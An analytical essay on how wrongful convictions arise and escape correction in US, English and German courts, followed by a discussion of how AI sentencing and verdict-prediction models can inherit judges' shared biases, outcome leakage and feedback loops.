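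More open-minded reviewers would reduce the effect of confirmation bias, but they would still be reading a file in which the mistake is hard to see. Someone has to find evidence that the earlier reviewers lacked. If each further review caught a tenth of the remaining errors, it would take seven reviews to halve them. One new source of evidence that caught half of the errors would do as much.

### From first suspicion to verdict

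Detectives have the first chance to avoid an error, because they can still look for other suspects. Tunnel vision, the tendency to settle on one conclusion and filter all later evidence through it, can make them miss that chance. Findley and Scott (2006), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Tunnel Vision in Criminal Cases*, saw it in almost every one of more than 170 US cases in which DNA tests cleared a convicted person. They trace it partly to ordinary habits of thought, such as confirmation bias, which experiments have measured in judges and prosecutors. Pressure on police and prosecutors to pursue a suspect makes it worse. Some rules and training openly encourage it, for example by advising interrogators to treat a suspect's denials as an obstacle.

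Tunnel vision is easy to diagnose after a mistake has come to light. Detectives who focused on one suspect and were right may have behaved the same way, but few people study their cases. Findley and Scott's examples therefore show how tunnel vision can mislead an investigation, but not how often it does.

An Oklahoma court sentenced Ron Williamson to death in 1988 for a 1982 murder. The prosecution relied on hair comparisons, informants and Williamson's account of a dream, which it treated as a confession. According to *Harmless Errors Are Harming Our Courts’ Integrity* (Wetmore, 2026), DNA tests in 1999 identified the killer as Glenn Gore, one of the prosecution's main witnesses.

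Forensic scientists could provide an independent check on the police, but they often know whom the police suspect, and psychologists have found that they also tend to favour the side that hired them. *Judging Innocence*, the law professor Brandon Garrett's 2008 study of the first 200 people in the United States cleared by DNA testing after conviction, reports that forensic evidence helped to convict 57% of them. In a preliminary review of 61 of these trials, Garrett found that experts in 35 had given testimony that was improper even by the science of the time. A Montana expert told one jury that two people's head hair would look alike one time in a hundred, and that the odds of both head and pubic hair matching were one in ten thousand. He had made up the probabilities, and multiplying them would have been correct only if the two kinds of hair varied independently. Experts may give such testimony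 because they know whom the police suspect, or out of carelessness or dishonesty, and Garrett's figures cannot separate these causes.

Later reviewers depend on what police and prosecutors put in the file. German judges read that file before a trial, and they open the trial only if they think conviction is more likely than acquittal. In England and the United States, defence lawyers are supposed to find what the police missed, but many have little time. Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* that public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, have each had as many as 525 minor cases in Utah and 1,000 clients in Louisiana. Garrett's preliminary review found only two trials in which the defence had a forensic expert.

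Defence lawyers also can't use evidence that the authorities keep from them. The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists official misconduct, a category that includes hiding evidence, in at least 104 of the 147 US exonerations it had recorded for that year.

Most US convictions happen without a trial. About 95% of convictions for felonies, the more serious crimes, follow a plea bargain, in which the defendant agrees to plead guilty and the court hears no evidence (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014, *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*). In Harris County, Texas, scores of people pleaded guilty to possessing drugs before the laboratory had tested the substances, which turned out not to be illegal drugs. The county cleared nearly 140 defendants in four years, according to the registry's 2025 report, quoted in Levy (2026),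 *False or misleading forensic evidence remains a major factor*.

At trial, the evidence can look stronger than it is because its parts share a source. Suppose an eyewitness, a hair comparison and a prison informant each provide evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5. If the items are independent, the ratios multiply to 125. But the police may have hinted to the witness which photograph to choose, told the laboratory whom they had arrested, and given the informant details of the crime. All three items may then reflect little more than the original suspicion, and their combined ratio could be below 5. Mistaken eyewitnesses helped to convict 79% of the people in Garrett's study.

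### What appeal judges can correct

Appeal judges do not rehear the witnesses, so they mostly accept the trial court's view of the facts. This is partly sensible, because a jury that watched a witness testify knows things that a transcript leaves out. But it also narrows what an appeal checks. Findley's *Innocence Protection in the Appellate Process* points out that the public expects appeals to correct factual mistakes, while lawyers know that appeal courts are more concerned with whether the procedure was fair.

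A US defendant who argues that the evidence was too weak must show that no reasonable juror could have convicted, even when the court reads the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution. Testimony from a sincere but mistaken eyewitness is usually enough to defeat that argument. Garrett found written appeal rulings for 133 of the 200 people, and recorded their arguments and whether these won them a new trial.

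| Argument | Exonerated people who raised it | Won a new trial on it |
|---|---|---|
| The trial broke state rules of evidence | 80 | 6 |
| The evidence was too weak to convict | 60 | 1 |
| The police used a suggestive identification procedure | 29 | 0 |
| The authorities withheld evidence that helped the defence | 21 | 3 |
| The police coerced a confession | 16 | 0 |
| New evidence showed innocence, under state law | 16 | 0 |
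| Convicting an innocent person violates the Constitution | 5 | 0 |

In total, 18 of the 133 exonerated people (14%) won a new trial. Garrett then compared the 121 who had not been sentenced to death with 121 people who had not had a DNA test but were convicted of the same crimes, in the same state and at about the same time. Courts reversed the convictions of 11 of the exonerated people (9%) and 12 people in the comparison group (10%). On these figures, an innocent person was no more likely to win an appeal than others convicted of similar crimes.

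This comparison probably makes appeal courts look less discerning than they are. The exonerated group by definition excludes innocent people who won an appeal and went free without a DNA test, and the comparison group may include some innocent people. The groups are also too small to reveal a difference of a few percentage points. Appeal judges did sometimes notice a weak case. Eleven of the 18 successful appeals were won on arguments about unreliable evidence, and in about half of them the judges also commented on how weak the prosecution's case was.

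New juries convicted 12 of the 18 people who had won new trials, and DNA tests cleared the other six before a retrial could start. Garrett's list leaves out anyone whom a second jury acquitted, so this does not mean that retrials always fail. It does show that a second jury can repeat the first one's mistake when it hears much the same evidence. In 1983 and again in 1988, Pennsylvania juries convicted Subramanyam Vedam of killing a friend. He spent more than 40 years in prison, and the registry counts him among the exonerations of 2025.

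### Errors that courts call harmless

Appeal judges may agree that a trial contained an error but still uphold the conviction because they consider the error harmless. This harmless-error rule began as a sensible reform. According to Wetmore, English appeal courts in the 19th century overturned verdicts for trivial procedural errors, and English law then barred a second trial. Parliament told the judges in 1873 and again in 1907 to stop overturning verdicts on these grounds, at first with little effect. American courts also overturned verdicts this way, and the US Congress passed a similar law in 1919.

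In 1967, the US Supreme Court ruled that a violation of the defendant's constitutional rights is harmless only if the prosecution can show beyond reasonable doubt that it did not contribute to the verdict. Courts are therefore supposed to consider how the error affected the jury, but Wetmore argues that they have drifted towards asking whether the defendant was guilty anyway. The answers can differ. Suppose a jury heard an illegally obtained confession and an uncertain eyewitness. The confession probably decided the verdict, so the error was not harmless. But a judge who has read the confession may feel sure the defendant is guilty, and then find the eyewitness convincing enough to uphold the conviction.

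Courts called at least one error harmless in the cases of 43 of the 133 exonerated people in Garrett's study (32%). For 21 of the 133 (16%), a court agreed that the defendant's complaint was valid but refused a new trial because it considered the error harmless. Judges called the evidence "overwhelming" in 10% of the exonerated people's cases and 8% of the comparison cases, so that word was a poor guide to who was guilty.

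Christopher Tapp's case in Idaho shows how judges can go wrong when they remove one piece of evidence and weigh the rest. Police questioned Tapp repeatedly about a murder and rape and gave him details of the crime. He changed his story several times and finally implicated himself. DNA from the scene did not match him, but a jury convicted him in 1998. The state's appeal court agreed that police had violated his right to a lawyer when they took his statements on four days in January, but it called the error harmless, partly because he repeated his admissions in later interviews.

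That reasoning treats the later admissions as independent evidence. But if repeated questioning and leaked details produced the first admissions, they probably produced the later ones too. Removing the January statements then leaves admissions with the same flaw in the record. In 2019, police used genetic genealogy, which traces a person through relatives' DNA, to help identify the real perpetrator, and he confessed.

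Without a harmless-error rule, courts would have to repeat long trials over mistakes that affected nothing, and judges might become reluctant to admit that an error had happened. But to apply the rule, judges must estimate how strong the remaining evidence is, which is what the original trial may have got wrong.

### New evidence after the appeal

After the ordinary appeals, courts give great weight to finality, the principle that a case must end at some point. Witnesses forget, victims need to rely on the result, and courts have little time to rehear old cases, so the law sets deadlines and strict tests for new evidence. When Garrett wrote, Virginia generally gave people 21 days after trial to request a new one based on new evidence. The US Supreme Court had only assumed, for the sake of argument, that a strong enough case of innocence might stop an execution, and nobody had ever won on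 that basis.

Such rules worked badly with DNA testing, which often became available years after the trial. Wetmore, using Garrett's data, reports that courts at first denied testing to 16 of the 200, often because the evidence of guilt seemed strong. Bruce Godschalk's conviction rested largely on a confession containing details that the public did not know. A court refused him a test because of that confession, although he disputed it and a test could have checked it. A later test cleared him.

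At least 12 people lost in court even after early DNA results had excluded them. In Larry Holdren's case, DNA contradicted an expert's testimony about hair, but a federal appeal court called the discrepancy "at most harmless error". About a fifth of the 200 exonerees were cleared through a pardon from a governor or another official, often because no court would or could do so.

### The farmer in the Danube

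German courts faced a starker conflict between a verdict and new evidence in the case of Rudolf Rupp, a Bavarian farmer who disappeared in 2001. Members of his family told police they had killed him at home, cut up his body and fed parts of it to their animals, but later withdrew their confessions. Investigators found no trace of blood at the farm. In 2005, a court sentenced Rupp's wife and the former boyfriend of one of his daughters to eight and a half years in prison. In Germany, people tried for the most serious crimes can appeal only on points of law, so no second court heard the facts.

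In March 2009, Rupp's car was pulled from the Danube with his body inside, and the body had not been cut up. German law allows a retrial if new facts, taken together with the earlier evidence, give grounds for an acquittal. The first court to consider the request for a retrial refused it. The court accepted that Rupp might not have died in the way the verdict described, but held that the other findings still stood, including that he had come home that night and that his family had killed him as planned.

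Those other findings, however, depended heavily on the same confessions. Someone who had killed Rupp and pushed his car into a river had little reason to invent a dismemberment, while an innocent person under pressure from interrogators might well accept such a story. The discovery therefore lowered the likelihood ratio of the confessions as a whole, possibly to below 1, which would make them more typical of innocent suspects than of guilty ones. The court instead discarded the false part and gave the rest full weight, much as the Idaho judges did with Tapp.

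A higher court then ordered a retrial, and in 2011 the family were acquitted. How Rupp died remains unknown.

### Andrew Malkinson's seventeen years

Evidence that could have cleared Andrew Malkinson existed for years before anyone acted on it. In July 2003, a man raped a woman beside a motorway in Salford, near Manchester. She remembered scratching his face. Malkinson had no scratch when people saw him the next day, and no DNA linked him to the crime. But the woman and two other witnesses identified him, and in 2004 a jury convicted him by ten votes to two.

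The police did not tell the defence that the two other witnesses had criminal records, or disclose their photographs of the victim's hand, which supported her memory of the scratch. The jurors therefore did not have this evidence. The Court of Appeal, which hears appeals from serious criminal trials in England and Wales, did not have it either when it rejected Malkinson's first appeal in 2006.

By 2007, scientists had found another man's DNA on the victim's vest, and the police and prosecutors knew about it. In 2009, Malkinson applied to the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), a public body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice and can send cases back to the Court of Appeal. It turned him down in 2012 without ordering new tests, after its staff raised concerns about the cost. It rejected a second application in 2020. Malkinson could have applied for parole after about seven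 years, but he refused to admit a crime he had not committed and spent 17 years in prison.

After his release, the charity Appeal obtained new DNA evidence, and in 2022 further testing produced a match with another man in the national database. The commission then referred the case, and in July 2023 the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. The judges also found that the failure to disclose the photographs and criminal records had made the conviction unsafe. A 2024 review by the barrister Chris Henley concluded that the commission had missed its chance to refer the case after the first application.

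The jury and the first appeal judges could not weigh evidence that nobody had shown them. The commission could have provided the independent check that the other stages lacked, because it can obtain police files and order scientific tests. It did not use these powers fully, so its first two reviews added little to the trial and first appeal.

### How many convictions are wrong

Most wrongful convictions never come to light, so Gross and colleagues studied US death sentences, which lawyers and judges examine far more thoroughly than other punishments. Of the 7,482 people sentenced to death from 1973 to 2004, 117 (1.6%) were exonerated through proceedings that began by the end of 2004.

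This percentage underestimates how many were innocent, because some people had only just arrived on death row and many others had left it. Courts had reduced the sentences of more than a third to imprisonment, after which hardly anyone kept looking for mistakes in their cases. Gross and colleagues corrected for this with survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when some patients leave a study early.

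As a simplified example, suppose 1,000 people are sentenced to death and 10 are exonerated in the first ten years. Courts then move 500 of the other 990 off death row, and 10 of the remaining 490 are exonerated in the next ten years. A simple count gives 20 exonerations out of 1,000, or 2%. But people on death row had a 1% chance of exoneration in the first decade and about a 2% chance in the second, so about 3% would have been exonerated if everyone had stayed there.

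Gross and colleagues estimated that 4.1% of people sentenced to death would be exonerated if all of them remained under threat of execution for 21.4 years (95% interval 2.8% to 5.2%). The method assumes that people who leave death row are as likely to be innocent as those who stay. The researchers believe that those who were executed were less likely to be innocent and that those resentenced to prison were more likely to be, since judges who have doubts tend to reduce the sentence. They calculated that the estimate would still hold if nobody who was executed would have been exonerated, provided that those resentenced would have had 1.77 times the average chance of exoneration. If a fifth of those exonerated were guilty, the estimate would fall to 3.3%. The researchers consider 4.1% conservative because some innocent people are never cleared, however long they wait.

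The figure applies only to death sentences. Police and prosecutors may pursue a murder on weaker evidence than a burglary, which would make errors more common in murder cases, but nobody has data to test this. Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia put the error rate of US convictions at 0.027% by dividing known exonerations by all felony convictions. Nearly all of those exonerations were for murder or rape, so his calculation counts as correct every burglary or drug conviction that nobody has re-examined.

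Yearly counts of exonerations also depend on which convictions someone has investigated and when the registry learns of the results. Kim's *Nearly 150 Exonerations in 2024 Highlight Persistent Flaws* puts the registry's total since 1989 at 3,646 as of April 2025. By April 2026, the registry had added 97 exonerations for 2025, its lowest initial count for any year since 2013. That number will rise as the registry learns of more cases, as the 2024 count rose from 147 to 158 within a year. Large groups of related cases also cause the peaks. In 2022, 99 of the 105 exonerations for drug crimes were in Cook County, Illinois, where a Chicago police sergeant and his colleagues had planted drugs and weapons on people. A county with no exonerations may have honest police, or it may have wrongful convictions that nobody has investigated.

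The kinds of error in the registry are unrepresentative for the same reason. False or misleading forensic evidence played a part in 40% of the 2025 exonerations, up from about 28% the year before, and 32% involved crimes that never happened, such as an accident that police mistook for murder. The registry includes only errors that somebody managed to prove, and a street robbery usually leaves no DNA, so a mistaken identification in one may never reach the list.

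### What bias explains and what rules explain

Even an unbiased judge would miss many wrongful convictions because of rules, money and incentives. The defendant may have pleaded guilty, so the court heard no evidence. The deadline for new evidence may have passed, or the police may never have handed over evidence such as photographs.

Gross and colleagues provide the best measure of how much the effort put into reviewing a case matters. After prisoners left death row, their rate of exoneration fell to about one eighth of its earlier level. The people who left were, if anything, more likely to be innocent, so the rate fell because lawyers looked less hard for evidence and courts took it less seriously. The estimate is uncertain, with an interval from about one sixteenth to about one quarter, but even a fall to one quarter would be large.

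Bias is a better explanation where the rules and the evidence stayed the same and only the judges differed. In the Rupp case, one court refused a retrial and a higher court ordered it, under the same law and after the same discovery. In Garrett's study, 19 exonerated people had a judge who dissented from a ruling against them and called the prosecution's case weak. The majority had the same file, so the rules did not force them to see the evidence as strong. This does not prove confirmation bias in the majority, because judges also disagree through noise, and a dissenter who generally favours defendants will sometimes be right by chance.

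Rules and biases can also reinforce each other. A harmless-error rule requires judges to imagine how the trial would have gone without the error, but they already know the verdict, which exposes them to hindsight bias. Deference to the jury then prevents them from checking their impression by reassessing the witnesses. So a court might gain little from training its judges about bias without changing the rules, or from loosening a rule while its judges still presumed guilt.

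### Bodies that look again

Several countries have created bodies that can investigate old cases outside the ordinary appeals. In the United States, many are conviction integrity units, which prosecutors set up to review their own offices' past convictions. Innocence organisations, mostly charities and university law clinics, do similar work for prisoners. According to Forensic Magazine's *Report Records Nearly 150 Exonerations in 2024*, conviction integrity units helped with 62 of the 147 exonerations in 2024 and innocence organisations with 53. They worked together on 22, so at least one of them was involved in 93.

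Prosecutors' units can open files the defence never saw, but they depend on a chief prosecutor willing to expose the office's mistakes. The registry was unsure whether the rise in exonerations would continue after voters replaced the chief prosecutors in Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston in 2024. The low count for 2025 could be a result of those elections, but it could also be due to late reporting and the absence of a large group of drug cases.

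North Carolina has a more independent arrangement. In 2006, the state established the Innocence Inquiry Commission, a neutral agency that investigates claims of innocence after conviction. The commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) notes that a new national commission in Canada had not yet begun work.

England's CCRC, which started in 1997, is the best-known body of this kind. It refers only a small share of the applications it receives, and it may normally refer a conviction only if it sees a "real possibility" that the Court of Appeal will not uphold it. In effect, it has to predict what the judges will do. If the judges are reluctant to overturn jury verdicts, a commission that predicts them accurately will refer few cases, and the judges will rarely see cases that might change their minds. In terms of the arithmetic above, the test makes the commission's check depend on the court's,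 though the two could be independent.

In February 2025, the Law Commission, which advises the government on changes to the law of England and Wales, provisionally proposed replacing the "real possibility" test. The Criminal Cases Review Commission would instead refer a case when it itself thinks the conviction may be unsafe. Only Parliament can replace the test, because it is in a 1995 Act. The consultation also covered how long the authorities must keep evidence and when a convicted person can have it tested.

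The CCRC's chair, Helen Pitcher, resigned in January 2025 after the Malkinson case, and ministers appointed the former victims' commissioner Vera Baird as interim chair to review how the commission works. New leaders can order more tests without waiting for a new law. Case-by-case review may still be too slow when one cause produces many errors. In 2024, Parliament itself quashed hundreds of convictions from the Post Office scandal because they rested on faulty accounting software.

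### Using AI to find wrongful convictions

There is little documented use of AI to find innocent prisoners. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, the Innocence Project, the US charity that did most to establish DNA exonerations, receives about 2,000 requests for help a year and has worked on new tools with experts in "emerging technologies", a term that could include AI or many other technologies.

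Cheong and colleagues interviewed 17 people who work in US public defence, 16 of them current or former public defenders. The interviewees thought AI would be most useful for going through large amounts of evidence, such as digital records, and least useful in the courtroom. But 59% had never used it for work, because of its cost, office rules, worries about confidentiality and poor results. Few people responded to the invitation, so the sample may not be typical. After a conviction, AI could also help a review body search long case files for contradictions between witness statements or for exhibits that nobody has tested.

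The psychologist and lawyer Moa Lidén, who led the Swedish experiment on detention, used regression, a standard statistical method, to predict how judges decide petitions for new criminal trials in a 2024 article listed on Uppsala University's *Moa Lidén* page. Such a model could help show which facts sway judges. But a review body that used it to choose cases would have the same problem as the CCRC with its "real possibility" test, because a petition with a low predicted chance might come from a guilty person or from an innocent one whom judges tend to disbelieve.

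Base rates also matter for any tool that sorts requests. Suppose 100 of 2,000 applicants are innocent, and a model flags 80% of the innocent and 10% of the guilty. It flags 80 innocent people and 190 guilty ones, so staff can find most of the innocent by reading 270 files instead of 2,000. But it misses 20 innocent people. If the organisation rejects everyone without a flag, it wrongly turns those 20 down once more. If staff use the flags only to decide which files to read first, the 20 will wait longer but still have a chance.

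## What a model learns from past judgments

A judgment-prediction model learns from the decisions that courts have left standing, including wrongful convictions that nobody has discovered. Its developers collect the facts and court decisions from thousands of past cases, then adjust the model until its answers match those decisions as closely as possible. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, trained a language model this way on about 66,000 Chinese criminal cases. The model received a reward when its prison term fell in the same range as the court's, and a further reward when another language model approved the sentencing factors it had listed. The training included no information about whether the court's term was right.

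### Noise averages out and bias stays

It helps to split each past sentence into three parts:

past sentence = right answer + shared bias + noise

Suppose the right sentence for a certain kind of burglary is 24 months, but judges give 28 months on average, with a standard deviation of 8 months. If nothing in the case file predicts how a sentence will differ from that average, a model trained on these sentences minimizes its squared error by predicting 28 months every time. A judge's root-mean-square error is √(4² + 8²) = 8.9 months. The model's error is 4 months, all of it from the judges' shared bias.

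| Who sets the sentence | Bias | Remaining scatter | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 4 months | 8 months | 8.9 months |
| Average of 3 similar past sentences | 4 months | 4.6 months | 6.1 months |
| Average of 100 similar past sentences | 4 months | 0.8 months | 4.1 months |
| Model that has learned the average exactly | 4 months | 0 | 4 months |

The model is more than twice as accurate as a single judge, but some burglars may still prefer a judge. The model gives every burglar 28 months. If the judges' sentences follow a bell curve, about 31% of burglars would get 24 months or less from a judge, and about 7% would get more than 40. About a third of the judges would also come closer to 24 months than the model does, though nobody could say in advance which ones.

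The table's second row matters because newer systems look up past cases while they work. Chen, Li and colleagues' system can search statutes, sentencing guidelines, legal books and precedents, and retrieves three results per search by default. If a model mostly follows three precedents, it removes less of the noise and still none of the bias. *LegalEvolver* (2026), which describes another predictor tested on Chinese criminal cases, warns that such systems can inherit errors and social biases from the collections they search as well as from their training data. A model with no bias of its own could therefore pick one up from the precedents.

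The model learns the judges' average error, even if most judges don't share it. Suppose a quarter of the judges add 16 months to every burglar's sentence and the others add nothing. The average error is 4 months. Before the court adopted the model, three in four burglars would have had a judge without this bias, but now all of them get 4 extra months.

### The judges' average as a benchmark

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study by researchers at the University of Haifa, compares the sentences that 123 retired judges gave in two invented cases, one of rape and one of violence, with those that GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in the same cases. Some prompts contained only the task, some added worked examples, and some asked the model to reason step by step. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges', and all the models came closer to the judges'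 average than the judges themselves did.

Some of the difference in variation is expected, because the 123 judges are different people, while the repeated answers all come from one model. The comparison is still relevant, because a court that used one model for every case would get that consistency.

The researchers accept that nobody knows the correct sentence, and they call the average of the judges' sentences a conservative benchmark. That is reasonable, because no other single figure gives the judges a smaller average squared error. They argue that a model that beats the judges even on this measure is closer than the judges are to any plausible right answer.

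That conclusion holds only if the judges' average is fairly near the right answer. In the burglary example, a model that gives 31 months is 3 months from the judges' average and 7 from the right answer, which is still better than a judge's typical 8.9. Now suppose that the judges' shared bias is 10 months, so that they average 34:

| Who sets the sentence | Distance from the judges' average (34 months) | Distance from the right answer (24 months) |
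|---|---|---|
| A typical judge | 8 months | 12.8 months |
| A model that gives 39 months | 5 months | 15 months |
| A model that gives 24 months | 10 months | 0 |

On the Haifa benchmark, the model that gives 39 months scores better than the judges, while the model that gives the right sentence scores worse. Adding more judges would not solve this, because they share a bias. With a spread of 8 months, chance shifts the average of 123 judges by only about 0.7 months, and 10,000 judges with the same bias would still average 34 months.

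The Haifa study is therefore evidence that language models reduce noise, at least on two cases, but it doesn't show whether they share judges' biases. The researchers could have tested for shared bias by writing two versions of each case that differed only in an irrelevant detail. If that detail had affected both the 123 judges and the models, the models would still have come close to the judges' average in each version, but the average would have differed between versions.

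Agreement with real sentences has the same limitation. In the pilot study *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), language models' sentences correlated strongly with the courts' sentences and were about as severe. The correlation would be the same if every sentence were 4 months longer. The similar severity indicates that the models match the courts' usual level, which may be too high, too low or right.

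### Verdicts of guilt

Developers test a predictor on cases they held out of training. Suppose these are 900 convictions and 100 acquittals, and 20 of the convicted people are innocent, though nobody knows it. A model that matches every verdict scores 100% and convicts the same 20 innocent people. A model that got every case right would score 98%, and its developers would try to correct the 20 "errors". Developers can't adjust the score for wrongful convictions because nobody knows how many there are.

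Averaging works differently for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose ten defendants have similar files, and 60% of judges would convict on evidence like this. If judges are assigned at random, six of the ten would be convicted on average and four would go free. A model that returns the most likely verdict convicts all ten. If only 40% of judges would convict, the model acquits all ten. A model that predicts sentences preserves the judges' leaning, but one that predicts verdicts can turn a modest leaning into a uniform rule. A court could avoid this by asking the model for the probability of a conviction instead of a verdict, as long as nobody then treats 60% as "guilty".

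Past verdicts are also lopsided, because most criminal cases in the usual training sets end in conviction. Adding artificially written innocent cases does not reliably correct this. In the test by Jeong and Lee, the model trained that way called most of the real South Korean acquittals guilty. It also called 47.60% of innocent defendants guilty in a set of artificial cases it had not been trained on. Jeong and Lee think it had learned to recognise signs that a case had been rewritten instead of signs of innocence. The change of country may also have contributed, since the model was trained on Chinese cases.

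### Outcomes that nobody observed

A model can learn from what happened after a judge's decision instead of from the decision itself. A bail model, for example, can predict whether a defendant will return to court. This avoids copying the judges' mistakes but introduces the selective labels problem, since developers know the outcome only for defendants whom a judge released.

Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper. The judge also sees them in person and notices things missing from the record, such as remorse or a gang tattoo (examples from Dyevre and Shahvaroughi). The judge jails the 40 who seem most dangerous and releases 60, of whom 6 (10%) fail to return to court. If 12 of the jailed 40 would also have failed to return, the true rate for the whole group is 18%. A model trained on the released defendants learns 10% and may recommend releasing everyone. If the judge had instead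 reacted to irrelevant things, such as a slouch, the released 60 would be typical of the group and the model's figure would be about right. The model's error therefore depends on how well the judge's extra information predicts failure to return, which the data do not record.

No one can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which makes it hard to compare a model's decisions with a judge's. Researchers can get around this when courts assign cases at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 60 of a similar 100. Researchers use the model to pick the 30 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90, treat them as if they had been jailed, and compare the remaining 60 with the strict judge's 60. Both groups of 60 were actually released, so researchers know how they behaved.

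In 2018, Kleinberg and colleagues used this kind of comparison to study bail decisions in New York, and their study became the standard one on the problem. According to Posner and Saran, a model with the same information as the judges could have cut jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime. Inconsistent judges do little harm to the method because, as BI Norwegian Business School explains, those who choose the tough decision in a case are still stricter on average than those who don't.

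Some of the model's advantage came from a difference in aims. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return, but Posner and Saran note that many judges also considered public safety and the seriousness of the charge. A judge who jails a violent defendant likely to return for trial disobeys the statute, but has not necessarily misjudged his risk of not returning.

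Developers also create gaps when they clean their data. Chen, Li and colleagues followed an established procedure that removes cases with several charges, life sentences, death sentences or no prison time. The procedure makes models easier to compare. But a model trained only on people who went to prison has no examples from which to learn when prison is unnecessary.

### Facts written after the decision

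Most models that predict judgments use the facts as the court described them in its published judgment. The judge wrote that description after deciding the case, and partly to justify the result, so it may reveal the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

For *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) collected 33,158 claims from 13,253 decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. A language model had summarised the facts of each case, with instructions to leave out the outcome. But for 289 of the 1,128 claims in the test set (25.6%), at least one of two human annotators thought the text revealed the outcome.

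The researchers then took the 5,000 most common three-word phrases and had a language model flag those likely to reveal who won. It flagged 200, including "respondents failed to". A simple predictor using only these 200 phrases did better than law doctoral students who specialised in employment law and had read the full summaries.

When Watson and colleagues removed the 200 phrases and retrained the predictor, it did almost as well as before. They conclude that such models also find useful information in the facts. That may be too optimistic, because the language model that flagged the phrases may have missed many revealing ones. On a sample of 30 phrases, a law professor agreed with it only 53% of the time and a doctoral candidate 67%. The choice of facts can also reveal the result, even when the wording is neutral, and removing phrases cannot prevent that. Watson and colleagues also cite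 an earlier study of the European Court of Human Rights, in which predictors did worse on documents written before the judgment. Those documents may have been incomplete, which would also lower the score.

A judge's confirmation bias can reach the model through the judge's account of the facts. Suppose a judge who already believes the defendant is guilty finds the alibi witness unconvincing and describes her as "vague and hesitant". A model that reads this description would correctly predict a conviction without having learned anything about alibis, because the judge's assessment of the witness is already in the facts. In a new case, the model would get a transcript of the witness's testimony without the judge's opinion of her, so its accuracy in testing would not be a reliable guide to its performance.

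A model can also reach the right answer from the wrong facts. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) examined four language models, two of them specialised in law. In one case, Andy chased a man with an axe and bit him, causing a slight injury, and Bob hit the man with a shovel and killed him. The model correctly chose "assault" for Andy. The researchers then hid every possible combination of phrases in the file and recorded how the model's score for "assault" changed. Bob's shovel, the victim's death and the word "morning" had all affected Andy's score. Across the cases studied, more than half of the patterns behind the models' answers had no reasonable link to the judgment.

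The researchers chose their cases to illustrate the problem, not to measure how common it is. Their labels, which came from 16 legal experts and volunteers, are also debatable. For example, "had an argument" is labelled irrelevant to Andy's offence, although an argument could bear on his intentions. The shovel's label is not in doubt, because Andy never used it.

### Whether written opinions teach the bias

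Judges rarely admit to a bias in writing, so models may not learn it. None of the federal judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy, though it had affected their votes. Posner and Saran suggest that a language model learns the "official story", in which judges apply clear rules and have little discretion, because most writing about courts describes them that way. That would explain why GPT-4o ignored sympathy even when they told it to decide as a legal realist.

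The argument works for a model that has learned from what judges write, but it is weaker for one trained to match what they decide. Posner and Saran say that their conclusion would not apply to models with further training of that kind, and that nobody has evidence of how such models decide cases. Suppose judges give longer prison sentences to unemployed burglars but always cite the seriousness of the crime as the reason. If the files mention whether the burglar had a job, a model trained to match the prison sentences will learn the pattern despite the stated reason.

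Whether a model repeats a bias depends mostly on whether the text includes the fact that triggers it. If judges are harsher on men with untrustworthy faces but no judgment describes a face, the model cannot learn to treat those men differently. The effect of faces is then noise in the data, and the model learns only its average over all defendants. The prosecutor's demand, however, is often in the file. If judges add 3 months for every extra 10 months that prosecutors request, a model trained with the demand will learn to do the same, while a model trained without it will learn only the average effect.

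Deleting a fact such as race may not remove its influence, because other facts can stand in for it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that US risk scores leave out race but usually include age, which is related to race in US criminal data because Black defendants tend to be younger than white ones. Leaving out sex can also cause errors, because a score that treats women like men tends to overestimate women's risk of reoffending.

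A model that knows which judge is hearing a case can learn that judge's habits and reproduce them, while a model without that information treats the differences between judges as noise. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes a study by Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta in which models predicted asylum decisions accurately but relied less on the merits of the claims than on circumstances such as the hearing date and, above all, which judge heard the case. The researchers then looked closely at six judges, three who granted asylum unusually often and three who did so rarely or never. Reproducing a judge's habits is useful for a lawyer who wants to forecast a hearing, but a court would not want a system that decides claims to do it.

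A developer might build a model that decides cases and explains its decisions just as judges do. Posner and Saran point out that such a model would give legal reasons for decisions it had reached on other grounds, and they doubt that a democracy would accept it.

### Models trained on judgments they helped to shape

Once judges use a model, its advice affects the decisions that later models learn from. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of more than 50,000 convictions in Virginia, where software gave judges a risk score for each offender. When the software recommended an alternative to jail, low-risk offenders became 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. A sentencing model trained on these cases would learn from decisions that reflect both the judges' own views and the software's recommendations.

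Researchers do not appear to have followed a court through several rounds of such retraining, but the burglary example shows what to expect. Suppose the model recommends 28 months, and each judge settles halfway between that and the sentence they had in mind. The average stays at 28, so the bias doesn't grow. The scatter falls from 8 months to 4, so the retrained model matches the court's sentences much better than its predecessor did, and its developers would see a large improvement in the test score. But its recommendation is still 4 months from the right answer, and a researcher would find less disagreement between judges to investigate.

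Now suppose the model has a fault of its own and recommends 34 months. The judges' sentences average 31, so the next model recommends 31, and the one after that 29.5. The fault fades as long as the judges' own views stay at 28. But judges learn what is normal partly from recent sentences. If their idea of a normal burglary sentence also moves to 31, they will keep giving 31 months and later models will keep recommending it, so the fault will no longer fade.

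Verdicts are riskier to learn from. If 60% of judges would convict on a certain kind of evidence, a model that returns the most likely verdict will return "guilty" every time. If half the judges then adopt its answer and the others decide as before, the conviction rate on that evidence rises to 80%, and the next model trains on an even larger share of guilty verdicts.

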